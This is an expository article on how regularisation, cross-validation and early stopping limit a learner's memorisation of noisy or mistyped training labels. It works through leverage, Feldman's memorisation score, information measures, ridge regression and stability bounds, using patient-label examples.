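# How regularisation and cross-validation guard against memorised training labels, and when they fail

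## Background: noisy labels, training error and held-out data

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, works out a prediction rule from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input x, such as a patient's age and blood measurements, with a label y, such as whether the patient relapsed within a year. The learner takes in a collection of these pairs, called the training set, and returns a predictor, a function h that gives a label for any input. The predictor is meant for new inputs, since a hospital already knows which of last year's patients relapsed.

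To compare predictors one needs a loss, a number for how bad a prediction is once the label is known. For yes-or-no labels the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one; for numerical labels it is usually the squared difference. The training error of h is its average loss on the n training examples:

training error = (1/n) × Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Its population error is the expected loss on a fresh pair from the distribution that produced the data:

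population error = E[loss(h(x), y)]

The generalisation gap is the population error minus the training error. Practitioners can compute the training error from the training data, but not the population error, because they do not know the distribution that the data come from. They therefore estimate the population error on examples withheld from training, as the chapter *Generalization* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains.

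### Noise and systematic error in labels

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, begin with the simplest case, in which the input settles the label. Their example is a newcomer to an island who learns to tell tasty papayas from colour and softness. They soon drop the assumption, since two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different. For numerical labels the more realistic picture is

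y = f(x) + ε

where f(x) is the average label for input x, and ε is label noise, the part that nobody can predict from x. For yes-or-no labels, f(x) is the probability of a "yes" at x. The best possible predictor answers "yes" wherever that probability is at least one half, and *Understanding Machine Learning* sets it as an exercise to show that no other predictor has a lower population error.

If ε has variance σ², no predictor can have an expected squared error below σ², however much data it has. Shalizi (2009), in the lecture notes *Evaluating Predictive Models*, adds that this holds even if one believes the universe is deterministic, because the inputs are a very coarse description of the world and whatever they leave out appears as randomness. The noise therefore depends on which inputs are used, and adding a genetic test that predicts relapse would move part of ε into f(x).

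A wrong label is not always noise in this sense. If a clerk who types in outcomes hits the wrong key one time in twenty, whoever the patient is, those errors are label noise. If the clinic's coding rule records every patient over eighty who moves to a nursing home as a relapse, the error is systematic. It follows a pattern in the input and will recur in next year's labels. In the formula it belongs to f(x), since f describes the labels that the clinic produces, true or false. A learner that picks up the coding rule will carry it over correctly to new labels from the same clinic. Held-out labels from that clinic contain the same error, so finding it requires some outside check on the labels.

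### One hundred coin-flip patients

If we toss a fair coin to label each of 100 patients, no two of whom have the same measurements, the labels are all noise. Every predictor then has a population error of exactly one half.

A lookup table nevertheless achieves a perfect training score. It stores the 100 patients' labels, returns them for those patients and answers "no" for everyone else. Its training error is zero, but it is right only about half the time on new patients. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David build the same table for papayas whose labels contain no noise. Half the papayas are tasty and the table predicts "not tasty" for any it hasn't stored, so its population error is one half. A lookup table can therefore fail without label noise, although in the patient example the labels were coin flips and no rule could have done better on new patients. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also include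 an exercise in writing the table as a polynomial with a cut-off, which means that an ordinary-looking formula can be a lookup table.

A nearest-neighbour rule also memorises the training labels, though less obviously. It gives each patient the label of the most similar patient in the training set. A patient who is already in the training set is their own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so the rule also has zero training error on the coin flips. It is still right only half the time on new patients.

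In a second group of 100 patients, the label is "yes" exactly when one blood measurement exceeds some threshold, and that measurement is the only input. The nearest-neighbour rule again has zero training error, but it misclassifies only new patients very close to the threshold, roughly one in 200 if the measurements are spread evenly over their range. Nobody can detect memorisation from training error, because the rule has zero training error both here and in the first group, where it is worthless for new patients.

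Between these extremes the effect is gradual, as Shalizi shows with a small simulation. He drew twenty points whose x and y were independent random numbers and fitted ten polynomials to them, from a constant up to the ninth order. Training error fell as the order rose. It could not have risen, because every lower-order polynomial is a special case of the higher ones, and a nineteenth-order curve would have passed through all twenty points. On 200 fresh points from the same source, error grew with the order and the constant did best. Part of this growth came from curves heading towards infinity beyond the range of the training points, but error still grew when he counted only the fresh points inside that range. When he repeated the simulation with a parabola as the true curve, the constant and the straight line also did badly, and the second-order polynomial did best.

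Shalizi explains that the training error of any fixed predictor equals its population error plus a random fluctuation that averages zero. A learner that searches for the lowest training error selects partly for low population error and partly for a fluctuation that happens to lower the training error. A more flexible family of predictors gives the learner more chances to find such a fluctuation.

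In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) observes that deep neural networks in practice typically reach 95 to 100 per cent accuracy on their training data, but often only 50 to 80 per cent on test data. He also defines an exact measure of memorisation.

### The two protections in outline

Regularisation is any change to training that limits how closely the predictor can follow individual labels. Its most familiar form is a penalty. Instead of minimising the loss alone, the learner minimises

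total training loss + λ × complexity of h

where the complexity might be the sum of the squared coefficients in a linear model, or the number of leaves in a decision tree, and λ sets how much fit the learner should give up for a simpler predictor. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook chapter *Overfitting*, note that the loss term comes to dominate as examples accumulate, so a fixed λ has most effect when data are scarce.

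A linear model trained on the coin-flip patients with a heavy penalty on its coefficients gives everyone nearly the same prediction. It still does no better than chance on new patients, because no model can. But it largely stops reproducing the individual coin flips, and its training error rises to near its population error. It is harder to determine how much a penalty restrains a large neural network. Researchers have studied this by training networks on deliberately randomised labels.

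Held-out validation measures how well a learner performs on data it wasn't trained on, but doesn't change the learner. If we set aside 20 of the 100 patients and build the lookup table from the other 80, it will get about ten of the 20 right, which exposes the memorisation. But the table still holds the same 80 labels, so a hospital that installs it anyway has gained nothing from the test. Validation prevents memorisation only when someone acts on the score, for instance by discarding the table or raising λ.

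Early stopping is a form of regularisation that uses validation on held-out examples to decide when to end training. As a learner fits the training data more closely with each step, training error keeps falling, while held-out error typically falls for a while and then starts to rise. Poole and Mackworth describe choosing the number of steps at which held-out error is lowest.

### How to hold data out

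The simplest procedure is a single split.

1. Shuffle the examples and put a part aside before any fitting, say 20 of the 100 patients.
2. Train on the remaining 80.
3. Predict the labels of the 20, compare them with the recorded labels and average the loss.

The shuffle matters because, as Shalizi points out, a random split is very unlikely to favour one kind of model beyond what it would achieve on new data. The method's weakness is that it holds out few cases. A predictor that guesses at random will call at least 13 of 20 coin flips correctly about 13 per cent of the time, and that 65 per cent accuracy could easily be mistaken for a modest discovery. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) replaces an 80:20 split with five-fold cross-validation because the result of a single split can depend on luck.

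In k-fold cross-validation every example gets a turn at being held out. With 100 patients and k = 5:

1. Shuffle the patients and divide them into five folds of 20.
2. Put the first fold aside, train from scratch on the other 80 patients and record the loss on each of the 20.
3. Do the same with each of the other folds, so that every patient receives one prediction from a model trained without that patient's label.
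4. Average the 100 losses.

To choose between settings, such as several values of λ, one runs all four steps for each setting, picks the one with the lowest average score and uses it to train a final model on all 100 patients. The five intermediate models are then no longer needed. The score therefore measures how well the training method works when it has 80 patients to learn from.

If the 100 held-out results were independent, a guesser's accuracy would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, compared with 11 for the single split. They are not quite independent, because the training sets overlap. Geisser (1975), in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, cautioned about this kind of dependence but still thought the method very useful for comparing predictors.

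Leave-one-out is the extreme case, in which every fold contains a single example. With 100 patients, the learner trains on 99 and predicts the one left out, repeating this for each patient. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, each prediction now has to come from the closest *other* patient, so the error on coin-flip labels rises from zero to about one half. Leave-one-out takes a lot of computation for most learners, because n examples require n rounds of training unless there is a shortcut for removing one example from a finished model. *Cross-Validation with Confidence* (2017) reports that most statistical packages default to five or ten folds instead.

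When people choose between models as well as score them, they use the data in three ways. The learner fits its predictor to the training set. People use the validation set to compare predictors and tune settings like λ. They use the test set to estimate error once, after all the choosing is over, and Poole and Mackworth insist that it can have no part in training. Validation scores cannot replace this final estimate, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Cross-validation usually replaces a separate validation set, but the test set stays separate. With 100 patients, one might set 20 aside for testing and run five-fold cross-validation on the other 80, in folds of 16.

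All these procedures use held-out patients as stand-ins for future ones. Arlot and Celisse state the usual condition in *Cross-validation procedures for model selection*: the held-out sample can serve as new data as long as the examples are independent draws from one distribution.

### Where the two protections came from

Ridge regression, the linear method that penalises squared coefficients, was developed for a different problem. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, wanted to handle strongly correlated inputs, which often occur in data from industrial processes. With such inputs, ordinary least squares produces huge, unstable coefficients that make no physical sense. Least squares computes (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, where X is the table of inputs and Y is the column of labels. Hoerl and Kennard added a small constant k to the diagonal of XᵀX, as Hoerl had first suggested in 1962. This biases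 the coefficients towards zero and makes them vary much less from sample to sample. They proved that some k above zero always gives coefficients with a lower mean squared error than least squares does. The proof doesn't identify this k, because it depends on the unknown coefficients, and Hoerl and Kennard thought no clear-cut automatic rule for picking it was possible. Today people usually pick it by cross-validation.

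Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, gave a general form to the old idea of splitting a sample. He traced it back to Larson, who in 1931 randomly divided the sample in an educational study to see how much a correlation shrank between building a predictor and testing it. Statisticians had also developed leave-one-out to score a predictor. Stone's contribution was to use that score to choose the predictor as well. Geisser independently reached the same method and called it predictive sample reuse. Arlot and Celisse credit him with the k-fold version, as an alternative that needs less computation than leave-one-out.

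Stone preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence". In the discussion printed with the paper, the statistician George Barnard called sample-splitting one of the most seriously neglected ideas in statistics. He was less enthusiastic about cross-validation. He objected that its flow chart had no outlet leading to further data, and he held that repeated observation is the real basis of science.

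## What it means to memorise a label

### The memorisation score

A predictor has memorised a training label if it gets the label right only because that label was in the training data. Feldman, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, makes this exact by comparing training with and without the example. The memorisation score of example i is

mem(i) = P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on all n examples) − P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on the other n − 1)

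The probabilities are over the learner's own randomness, such as the random starting weights of a neural network. If the learner has no randomness, each probability is 0 or 1. Feldman counts a label as memorised when its score exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5. Negative scores are possible, but he doesn't expect them from practical learners.

With the lookup table, a coin-flip patient labelled "yes" scores 1, because the table returns "yes" if that patient is in the training set and "no" otherwise. A coin-flip patient labelled "no" scores 0, because the table returns "no" either way, even though it stores that label too. The score therefore measures whether the prediction depends on the label, which can differ from whether the label is stored. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, a coin-flip patient scores 1 if the closest other patient has the opposite label, which happens about half the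 time. In the second group, where one blood measurement determines the label, only the patient nearest the threshold on each side can score 1.

If we average the score over all n examples, the first probability becomes the training accuracy and the second becomes the leave-one-out accuracy:

average score = training accuracy − leave-one-out accuracy

This holds for any learner and any dataset, so the gap between training accuracy and leave-one-out accuracy directly measures label memorisation. For the lookup table, the gap is about 50 percentage points, from 100 per cent in training to about 50 per cent with leave-one-out.

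The average score is also very close to the generalisation gap. Each leave-one-out prediction comes from a predictor trained on n − 1 examples and tested on a fresh one, and Feldman notes that one extra training example typically changes the population error by less than 1/n. So a network with 98 per cent accuracy on its training data and 70 per cent on new data has an average score of about 0.28. Feldman also points out that if a learner can't predict a label from the other examples, it can fit that label only by memorising it. When labels are assigned by coin flip, any training accuracy above one half therefore comes from memorisation or luck.

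Calculating the score exactly takes a separate round of training for every example. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) describes how Feldman and Zhang approximated it in 2020. They left out 30 per cent of the examples in each run and averaged over many runs, so that each example was present in some runs and absent from others. Even this takes hundreds or thousands of full training runs.

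### Leverage and optimism in least squares

For least squares we can calculate how strongly each label pulls on its own prediction without any retraining. The fitted values ŷ, which are the predictions for the training examples, are a linear function of the labels:

ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

X has one row per example and one column per coefficient, so H depends only on the inputs. Its diagonal entry hᵢᵢ is the leverage of example i. If yᵢ rises by one unit and nothing else changes, the fitted value ŷᵢ rises by hᵢᵢ. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. When the model is a single constant, the fitted value is the mean of the labels and every leverage is 1/n. When an example's leverage is 1, the fit passes through its label whatever the label's value.

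The sum of the leverages, which is the trace of H, is the effective degrees of freedom (df). This sum equals p for least squares with p linearly independent columns. In Shalizi's simulation with twenty points, the constant had 1 degree of freedom and the ninth-order polynomial had 10. A nineteenth-order polynomial would have 20, with every leverage equal to 1.

Efron showed in 1986 how label-following makes the training error too low. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, give a short proof. Keep the inputs fixed and draw a second set of labels y* at the same inputs, with the same averages f(xᵢ) but fresh noise of variance σ². The optimism of a fit is its expected squared error on these fresh labels minus its expected training error. For one example the two errors are

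E(y*ᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(f(xᵢ) − ŷᵢ)²

E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(f(xᵢ) − ŷᵢ)² − 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The first line has no covariance term because the fresh noise played no part in the fit. The old noise did, and the fitted value moved towards it. Subtracting the second line from the first and averaging over the examples gives

optimism = (2/n) × Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Nothing so far assumes least squares. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) calls these covariances "self-influence terms", and they are a close relative of Feldman's score. In a linear fit, ŷᵢ is the sum hᵢ₁y₁ + … + hᵢₙyₙ. If the noise in different labels is independent, only the term hᵢᵢyᵢ covaries with yᵢ, so the covariance is σ²hᵢᵢ. Hence

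optimism = 2σ² × df / n

When the ninth-order polynomial is fitted to twenty points of pure noise, its training error averages 0.5σ² and its error on fresh labels averages 1.5σ². The gap between them is 2σ² × 10/20 = σ². For a constant fitted to the same points, the two errors average 0.95σ² and 1.05σ².

Fresh labels at the same inputs are an easier test than new cases, whose inputs also differ. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) explains that this distinction matters most for interpolation. If ŷᵢ = yᵢ for every training example, the covariance between each label and its prediction is σ², so every interpolating predictor has exactly n degrees of freedom, whether it is smooth between the training points or swings wildly. Yet smooth and wildly swinging predictors can have very different population errors.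 The paper therefore proposes a second version of the degrees of freedom based on error at new inputs.

For nonlinear methods, statisticians define the degrees of freedom as the sum of the covariances divided by σ². Janson and colleagues show that this number can be far larger than the number of coefficients. Their example has two labels, each with a true average of 10,000 and a noise standard deviation of 1, and two inputs, each of which affects one label. The method may use only one input and picks the one that gives the lower training error, so it fits the larger label and predicts zero for the other. It has one coefficient, but in simulation it had about 5,630 degrees of freedom, because noise of about one unit determines which fitted value is near 10,000 and which is zero. Using the labels to choose between models is itself a way of following them, and counting coefficients doesn't measure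 it.

### The leave-one-out shortcut

Leverage also gives the leave-one-out prediction for each example. Let ŷ₋ᵢ be the prediction for example i from a least-squares fit to the other n − 1 examples. Put example i back, but with ŷ₋ᵢ in place of its real label. The existing fit already has the lowest possible squared error on the other examples, and its error on example i is now zero, so refitting changes nothing. Now restore the real label. This moves the label by yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ, and the fitted value moves by hᵢᵢ times as much:

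ŷᵢ = ŷ₋ᵢ + hᵢᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ)

Subtracting both sides from yᵢ and rearranging gives

yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − hᵢᵢ)

The leave-one-out residual is the ordinary residual divided by one minus the leverage.

Suppose an example has a label of 10.0, a fitted value of 9.9 and a leverage of 0.9. Its residual is only 0.1, but its leave-one-out residual is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0, so a model fitted to the other examples alone would have predicted 9.0. Including the example's label in the fit moved the prediction nine tenths of the way from 9.0 to 10.0. With a leverage of 0.05, the same residual would give a leave-one-out residual of only about 0.105.

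The formula for ŷᵢ gives the least-squares counterpart of the memorisation score. The difference between the predictions with and without the label is the leverage times the error of a model fitted to the other examples. An example with high leverage therefore needn't be memorised, since that model may already predict its label well. Leverage measures how far the fit would follow a surprising label, and it doesn't depend on what the label actually is.

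*Forbidden Knowledge and Specialized Training* (2022) credits the shortcut to Allen, who published it in 1974. Once the fit and its leverages are computed, each leave-one-out residual takes a single division. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) proves that the same formula holds for ridge regression, with the leverages of the ridge fit, because removing an example leaves the penalty unchanged. The formula fails when a leverage is exactly 1 because, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains, the remaining examples then don't determine a unique fit. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that such identities don't make leave-one-out fast for procedures that include arbitrary feature selection, or for deep networks.

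When all the leverages are small, 1/(1 − hᵢᵢ)² is about 1 + 2hᵢᵢ. If the model is also roughly right, the leave-one-out error exceeds the training error by about 2σ² × df/n, which is Efron's optimism. At high leverage, the gap is much larger than the optimism. For a correct model, an example with leverage 0.9 has an expected squared error of 1.9σ² on a fresh label at the same input, but 10σ² when we leave it out of the fit. In a polynomial fit, such examples tend to lie at the ends of the range, where there are no points beyond them to constrain the curve.

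### Bits of information about the labels

Scores and leverages concern one label at a time. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, work with a total for the whole training set, which they credit to Achille and Soatto. It is the mutual information between the trained weights w and the labels y, given the inputs x:

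I(w; y | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, w)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, not the matrix in the previous sections. The first term is the uncertainty about the labels given the inputs and the distribution that produced the data. The second is the uncertainty that remains given the weights as well.

For the 100 coin-flip patients the first term is 100 bits, one per toss. If a network reproduces all 100 labels, anyone with its weights and the inputs can run it and read the labels off. No uncertainty remains, so the weights must contain 100 bits about the labels. This is true of any architecture and any training method. A network that fits only some of the coin flips needs less. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that with two classes and a training error of r,

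bits per label ≥ 1 − entropy(r)

where entropy(r) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability r. A training error of one half needs no information at all, whereas an error of 11 per cent already needs half a bit per label.

They also give an example using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in which each label has an 80 per cent chance of being changed to a random wrong digit. A network whose weights contain no information about the noise will, on average, get at least 80 per cent of the training labels wrong. If the weights contain one bit of information about the noise per label, this minimum falls to 40.5 per cent.

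Ordinary training favours memorising labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues write the expected cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, as H(y | x), minus I(w; y | x), plus a term for how far the network's predicted probabilities are from the right ones. I(w; y | x) is the information the weights hold about the labels beyond what the inputs provide. Because it is subtracted, a learner can lower its loss by storing label noise in its weights.

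The information in the weights of a real network is very hard to calculate. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured the information in the network's predictions instead. They replaced a chosen share of the 60,000 MNIST training labels with random wrong digits, so they knew the true class of every image, and trained a small network for 200 epochs (passes through the data). Their measure is the information the predictions carry about the recorded label beyond what the true class reveals, as a fraction of the maximum. It is 0 if the predictions reflect none of the noise and 1 if they reflect all of it.

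With 40 per cent of the labels wrong, the network first learned the digits. After five epochs it gave the true class for about 96 per cent of the wrongly labelled images, and its test accuracy peaked at 96.5 per cent around the same time. It had fitted a tenth of the wrong labels by about epoch 12, half by epoch 20 and 98 per cent by the end, when test accuracy had fallen to 66 per cent. Across the noise levels, the information measure finished between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training images. On test images with freshly drawn noisy labels, it was between 0.01 and 0.03, which is consistent with the upward bias of such estimates in finite samples.

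A simpler measure is the share of wrong labels that the network reproduces, but some matches occur by chance. When all the labels were random, the network matched about 10 per cent of them after one epoch, while the information measure was still near zero. Baygorrea and Gomes found that correcting the simple share for chance removed most of this problem. Their information measure also stayed close to a lower bound calculated from training accuracies alone, so in these experiments it added little to those accuracies. They state that it differs from Feldman's score because it describes the predictions as a whole, not the effect of an example on its own prediction. They also claim no formal relation between their measure and the information in the weights. Their experiments cover one type of network, two small image datasets and artificial noise.

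One of their results shows that the way random labels are constructed matters. When they replaced every label with a random wrong digit, test accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, far below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. An image of a seven could have any label except seven, and the network learned this pattern and applied it to new images, so its errors were partly systematic. When they instead drew labels uniformly from all ten digits, test accuracy was 10.1 per cent.

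### A copied patient, a rare one and a mislabelled one

The definitions disagree on some ordinary cases. Suppose a clerk enters one of the coin-flip patients twice, with the same label both times. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, both copies score 0, because if we remove one, the other still supplies the label. Yet the predictor has stored a coin flip and would lose it if we removed both copies. The information measure is still one bit.

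The same effect occurs in least squares, but as a matter of degree. Adding an exact copy of the example with label 10.0 and leverage 0.9 gives each copy a leverage of 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. The fitted value moves closer to the label, from 9.9 to about 9.95, but the leave-one-out residual falls from 1.0 to 0.1. The leave-one-out residual therefore indicates much less memorisation, although the fit follows the label more closely. An ordinary train-test split is misleading in the same way when copies end up on both sides of it.

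Next, a patient in the training set might have a rare disease that always leads to relapse, and be correctly labelled "yes". The most similar other patients don't have the disease and didn't relapse. The nearest-neighbour rule predicts this patient's label correctly only when that label is in the training data, so the score is 1. In a least-squares model with a column marking the disease, the leverage is also 1, because no other example affects that column's coefficient. But the information measure is zero bits, because the disease determines the label for someone who knows the distribution, leaving no uncertainty for the weights to remove. The label is memorised in Feldman's sense even though it contains no noise, and he argues that memorising labels like this one can be necessary for the best accuracy.

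Finally, a clerk mistypes the label of a typical patient, whose neighbours all have the label this patient should have. The nearest-neighbour rule reproduces the mistake only while that record is in the training set, so the score is again 1. A majority vote among the fifteen nearest patients would outvote the mistake, and the score would be 0. The mistake doesn't change the patient's leverage in a least-squares fit, because leverage depends only on the inputs. If the clerk makes such mistakes at random one time in twenty, and the inputs otherwise determine the labels, a network that fits every label exactly must store about 0.29 bits per label.

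A high score therefore means that the rest of the data would not have predicted the label, and some labels with high scores are right. The survey *SoK* (2023) notes that during training, mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups. Wrong labels can also have low scores if the errors are systematic. If a clinic records every patient over eighty who moves to a nursing home as having relapsed, each of those labels is wrong but easy to predict from the others.

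### Interpolation, overfitting and verbatim recall

Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, which a learner can do with very little memorisation. The nearest-neighbour rule interpolates both groups of patients, but its average memorisation score is about one half for the coin flips and close to zero where the blood measurement determines the label. A network that fits 80 per cent of a set of coin flips has memorised a good deal without interpolating.

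Overfitting usually means fitting the training data more closely while increasing the population error, but memorisation need not increase it. The lookup table memorises coin flips, yet its population error is one half, and no predictor can do better on them.

Becker and colleagues tested the connection in image networks. They added an output layer that had to predict a random label for each training image, while the rest of the network trained only on the real labels. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this layer learned about 70 per cent of the random labels, so the network had kept enough detail to tell many individual images apart. Penalising the network for keeping such detail raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet but lowered it on CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset.

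Across individual CIFAR-100 images, success at predicting the random labels had a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman's score. Becker and colleagues argue that Feldman's score really measures generalisation, namely whether the rest of the training set predicts the example. This is fair, since the average score is nearly the generalisation gap. But their own measure captures whether a network retains enough detail to recognise an image, which it can do without relying on that detail to get the image's real label right. Label memorisation concerns only this reliance.

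Memorisation can also mean that a language model repeats a passage from its training text word for word. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes an extension of Feldman's score to text, called counterfactual memorisation, which likewise depends on whether a particular text was in the training data. This score can differ sharply from verbatim recall. A model may recite a famous speech perfectly after seeing thousands of copies, but removing any one copy would make almost no difference, so each copy would have a score near zero.

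## How regularisation limits the fitting of individual labels

### Ridge regression, direction by direction

Ridge regression is the easiest place to see how a penalty weakens a label's hold on its own prediction, because one can write out every step. It picks the coefficients that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

where λ is the constant that Hoerl and Kennard called k. The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, splits the table of inputs X into perpendicular directions. Each direction is a pattern u across the training examples, a list of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. Its singular value d measures how strongly the inputs vary along that pattern. A pattern common to many patients tends to have a large d, and one that separates a single patient from otherwise similar patients tends to have a small d.

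The directions don't interact, so we can solve for each one separately. Let z be the component of the labels along u. A coefficient c on this direction adds dc to the fit, so ridge regression minimises (z − dc)² + λc². The minimum is at c = dz/(d² + λ), which makes the fitted component

dc = z × d²/(d² + λ)

Least squares has λ = 0 and keeps all of z. With λ = 1, a direction with d² = 4 keeps 80 per cent of it (4/5), and a direction with d² = 0.1 keeps 9 per cent (0.1/1.1).

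In least squares, the leverage of example i is the sum of uᵢ² over all the directions. Ridge regression reduces it by multiplying each term by the fraction that its direction keeps. If an example has a leverage of 0.9, with 0.1 from the strong direction and 0.8 from the weak one, then setting λ = 1 reduces its leverage to 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.09, or about 0.15. Raising its label by one unit therefore raises its own prediction by about 0.15 units instead of 0.9. The two directions together contribute 0.89 effective degrees of freedom (df) instead of 2. The ridge fit is still linear in the labels, so the optimism is still 2σ² × df/n and shrinks in proportion to df.

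Ridge regression shrinks true patterns along with noise. Suppose the true averages have a component θ along some direction, so that z is θ plus noise of variance σ². The expected squared error of least squares in that direction is σ². If ridge regression keeps a fraction s of z, its expected squared error is (1 − s)²θ² + s²σ². In the weak direction, where s = 1/11, this is lower than the least squares error as long as θ² is below 1.2σ². In the strong direction, where s = 0.8, the threshold is 9σ². Ridge regression does worse than least squares mainly when there is a substantial true pattern along a weak direction, as with the one patient with a rare disease.

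### Five mistyped labels among 100 similar patients

Suppose 100 patients share a trait and should all have the label +1, but a clerk has mistyped five as −1. The model has one column with a 1 for every patient, plus 100 further columns, each with a 1 for a single patient and 0 for everyone else. It can fit both what the patients have in common and each patient's own label. The direction in which all the predictions change equally has d² = 101. The other 99 directions, in which the predictions change by different amounts for different patients, each have d² = 1.

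The average label is 0.9, and a mistyped label lies 1.9 below it. The fitted value for a mistyped patient is therefore

0.9 × 101/(101 + λ) − 1.9 × 1/(1 + λ)

With no penalty this is −1, the label the clerk entered by mistake. With λ = 1 it is −0.06, which still has the wrong sign. With λ = 2 it is +0.25, so the model gives the patient the correct label.

The effect of λ = 2 depends on the scale of the columns. If the individual columns contain a 10 instead of a 1, their directions have a d² of 100, and λ = 2 leaves the fitted value at −0.97. The penalty works only if it is large compared with the d² of the directions that the model uses to single out one patient.

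Regularisation also does little to correct systematic label errors. Suppose a column marks thirty patients who moved to a nursing home, so its squared length is 30. If it is perpendicular to the other columns, a ridge penalty with λ = 2 keeps 94 per cent of its unpenalised coefficient. If a coding rule wrongly records all thirty patients as relapses, the model will therefore reproduce most of that error.

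In this example, the prediction for new patients with the trait is about the same with either penalty. They have no column of their own in the training data, so their prediction comes from the shared column alone. It is 0.89 when the penalty is vanishingly small and 0.87 when λ = 2.

### Stability: a limit on what one example can change

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, used this kind of shrinkage to bound the generalisation gap. They define a learner as having uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any possible case by at most β. Those cases include the removed example, so a small β also limits how much an example can improve the prediction of its own label.

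They average the training loss instead of summing it. Call their penalty weight μ, which corresponds to λ/n in the ridge formula. Let w and w′ be the coefficients with and without example i. The two fits minimise objectives that differ by a single term of weight 1/n, while the penalty makes it costly to move away from either minimum. For a convex loss whose slope is at most L, Bousquet and Elisseeff deduce that

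2μ‖w − w′‖² ≤ (L/n) × (change in the prediction at xᵢ)

No prediction can change by more than κ‖w − w′‖, where κ is the length of the longest input. Substituting this on the right gives ‖w − w′‖ ≤ Lκ/(2μn), so that

change in any prediction ≤ Lκ²/(2μn)

The loss then changes by at most L times as much, which gives β. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

population error ≤ training error + 2β + (4nβ + M) × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

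where M is the largest possible loss. If μ stays fixed as n grows, β falls like 1/n and the whole gap falls like 1/√n. In the ridge formula, a fixed μ means a λ that grows in proportion to n. With a fixed λ, the bound on what one example can change doesn't shrink at all as data accumulate.

A learner that meets these conditions can't memorise coin flips, in the sense that its training loss on them must stay close to its population loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff draw the same conclusion in general terms, that a stable learner must make a significant number of training errors, though no more than the noise level.

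If the loss counts each answer only as right or wrong, β can only be 0 or 1, because a tiny change in a numerical output can flip the answer. A ridge model whose only features are a separate column for each coin-flip patient has fitted values yᵢ/(1 + λ). With labels of +1 and −1, these have the correct sign however large λ is. A heavy penalty makes the outputs tiny, but their signs still match all 100 coin flips. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore use a margin loss, which counts an answer as fully correct only if the output is on the correct side of zero and at least 1 away from it.

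For support vector machines, a family of classifiers with the same kind of penalty, their bound permits a gap of 0.26 at μ = 0.1, given 10,000 examples, inputs no longer than 1 and 95 per cent confidence. At μ = 0.01 the permitted gap is 2.5, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1. At μ = 1 it is only 0.04, but a penalty that strong keeps every output within 0.5 of zero. The small gap is then no use, because the classifier has barely learned anything and its margin loss on the training data is at least 0.5.

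The guarantee also requires bounded labels when the loss is squared error. With Gaussian noise, for instance, a single label can be arbitrarily far off, and *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules* (2019) points out that ridge regression is then not uniformly stable.

### Early stopping as a filter

Gradient descent improves a fit in small steps, each of which reduces the training loss a little. If it starts from zero coefficients and minimises squared error with no penalty, it closes the remaining gap in each direction at a rate proportional to d². After time t, the number of steps multiplied by the step size, a direction has kept the fraction

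1 − exp(−t d²)

At t = 1, the fitted share is 98 per cent for d² = 4 and 10 per cent for d² = 0.1, compared with 80 and 9 per cent for ridge regression with λ = 1. By t = 50, the share for the weak direction (d² = 0.1) has reached 99 per cent, so almost no protection remains.

The formula given by Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, covers both methods at once. With a penalty λ and a stopping time t, the fraction is

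d²/(d² + λ) × (1 − exp(−t(d² + λ)))

Letting the training time t grow without limit gives ridge regression, and setting the ridge penalty λ to zero gives early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report that Ali and colleagues compared the two in 2019 by matching λ to 1/t, and found that their expected errors stay within a constant factor of each other. Later work found that the best stopping time and the best λ need not give the same error, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová describe cases in which stopping early doesn't help.

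In the mistyped-labels example, the shared direction has d² = 101 and the individual ones have d² = 1, so gradient descent learns the shared pattern about a hundred times faster. At t = 0.05 the model has fitted 99 per cent of the group's average but only 5 per cent of each patient's deviation from it, and its prediction for a mistyped patient is +0.80. That prediction stays positive until t is about 0.64. After that the model reproduces the clerk's mistakes, almost exactly by t = 5. Stopping between 0.05 and 0.64 therefore gives a model that has learned the pattern and corrected all five errors.

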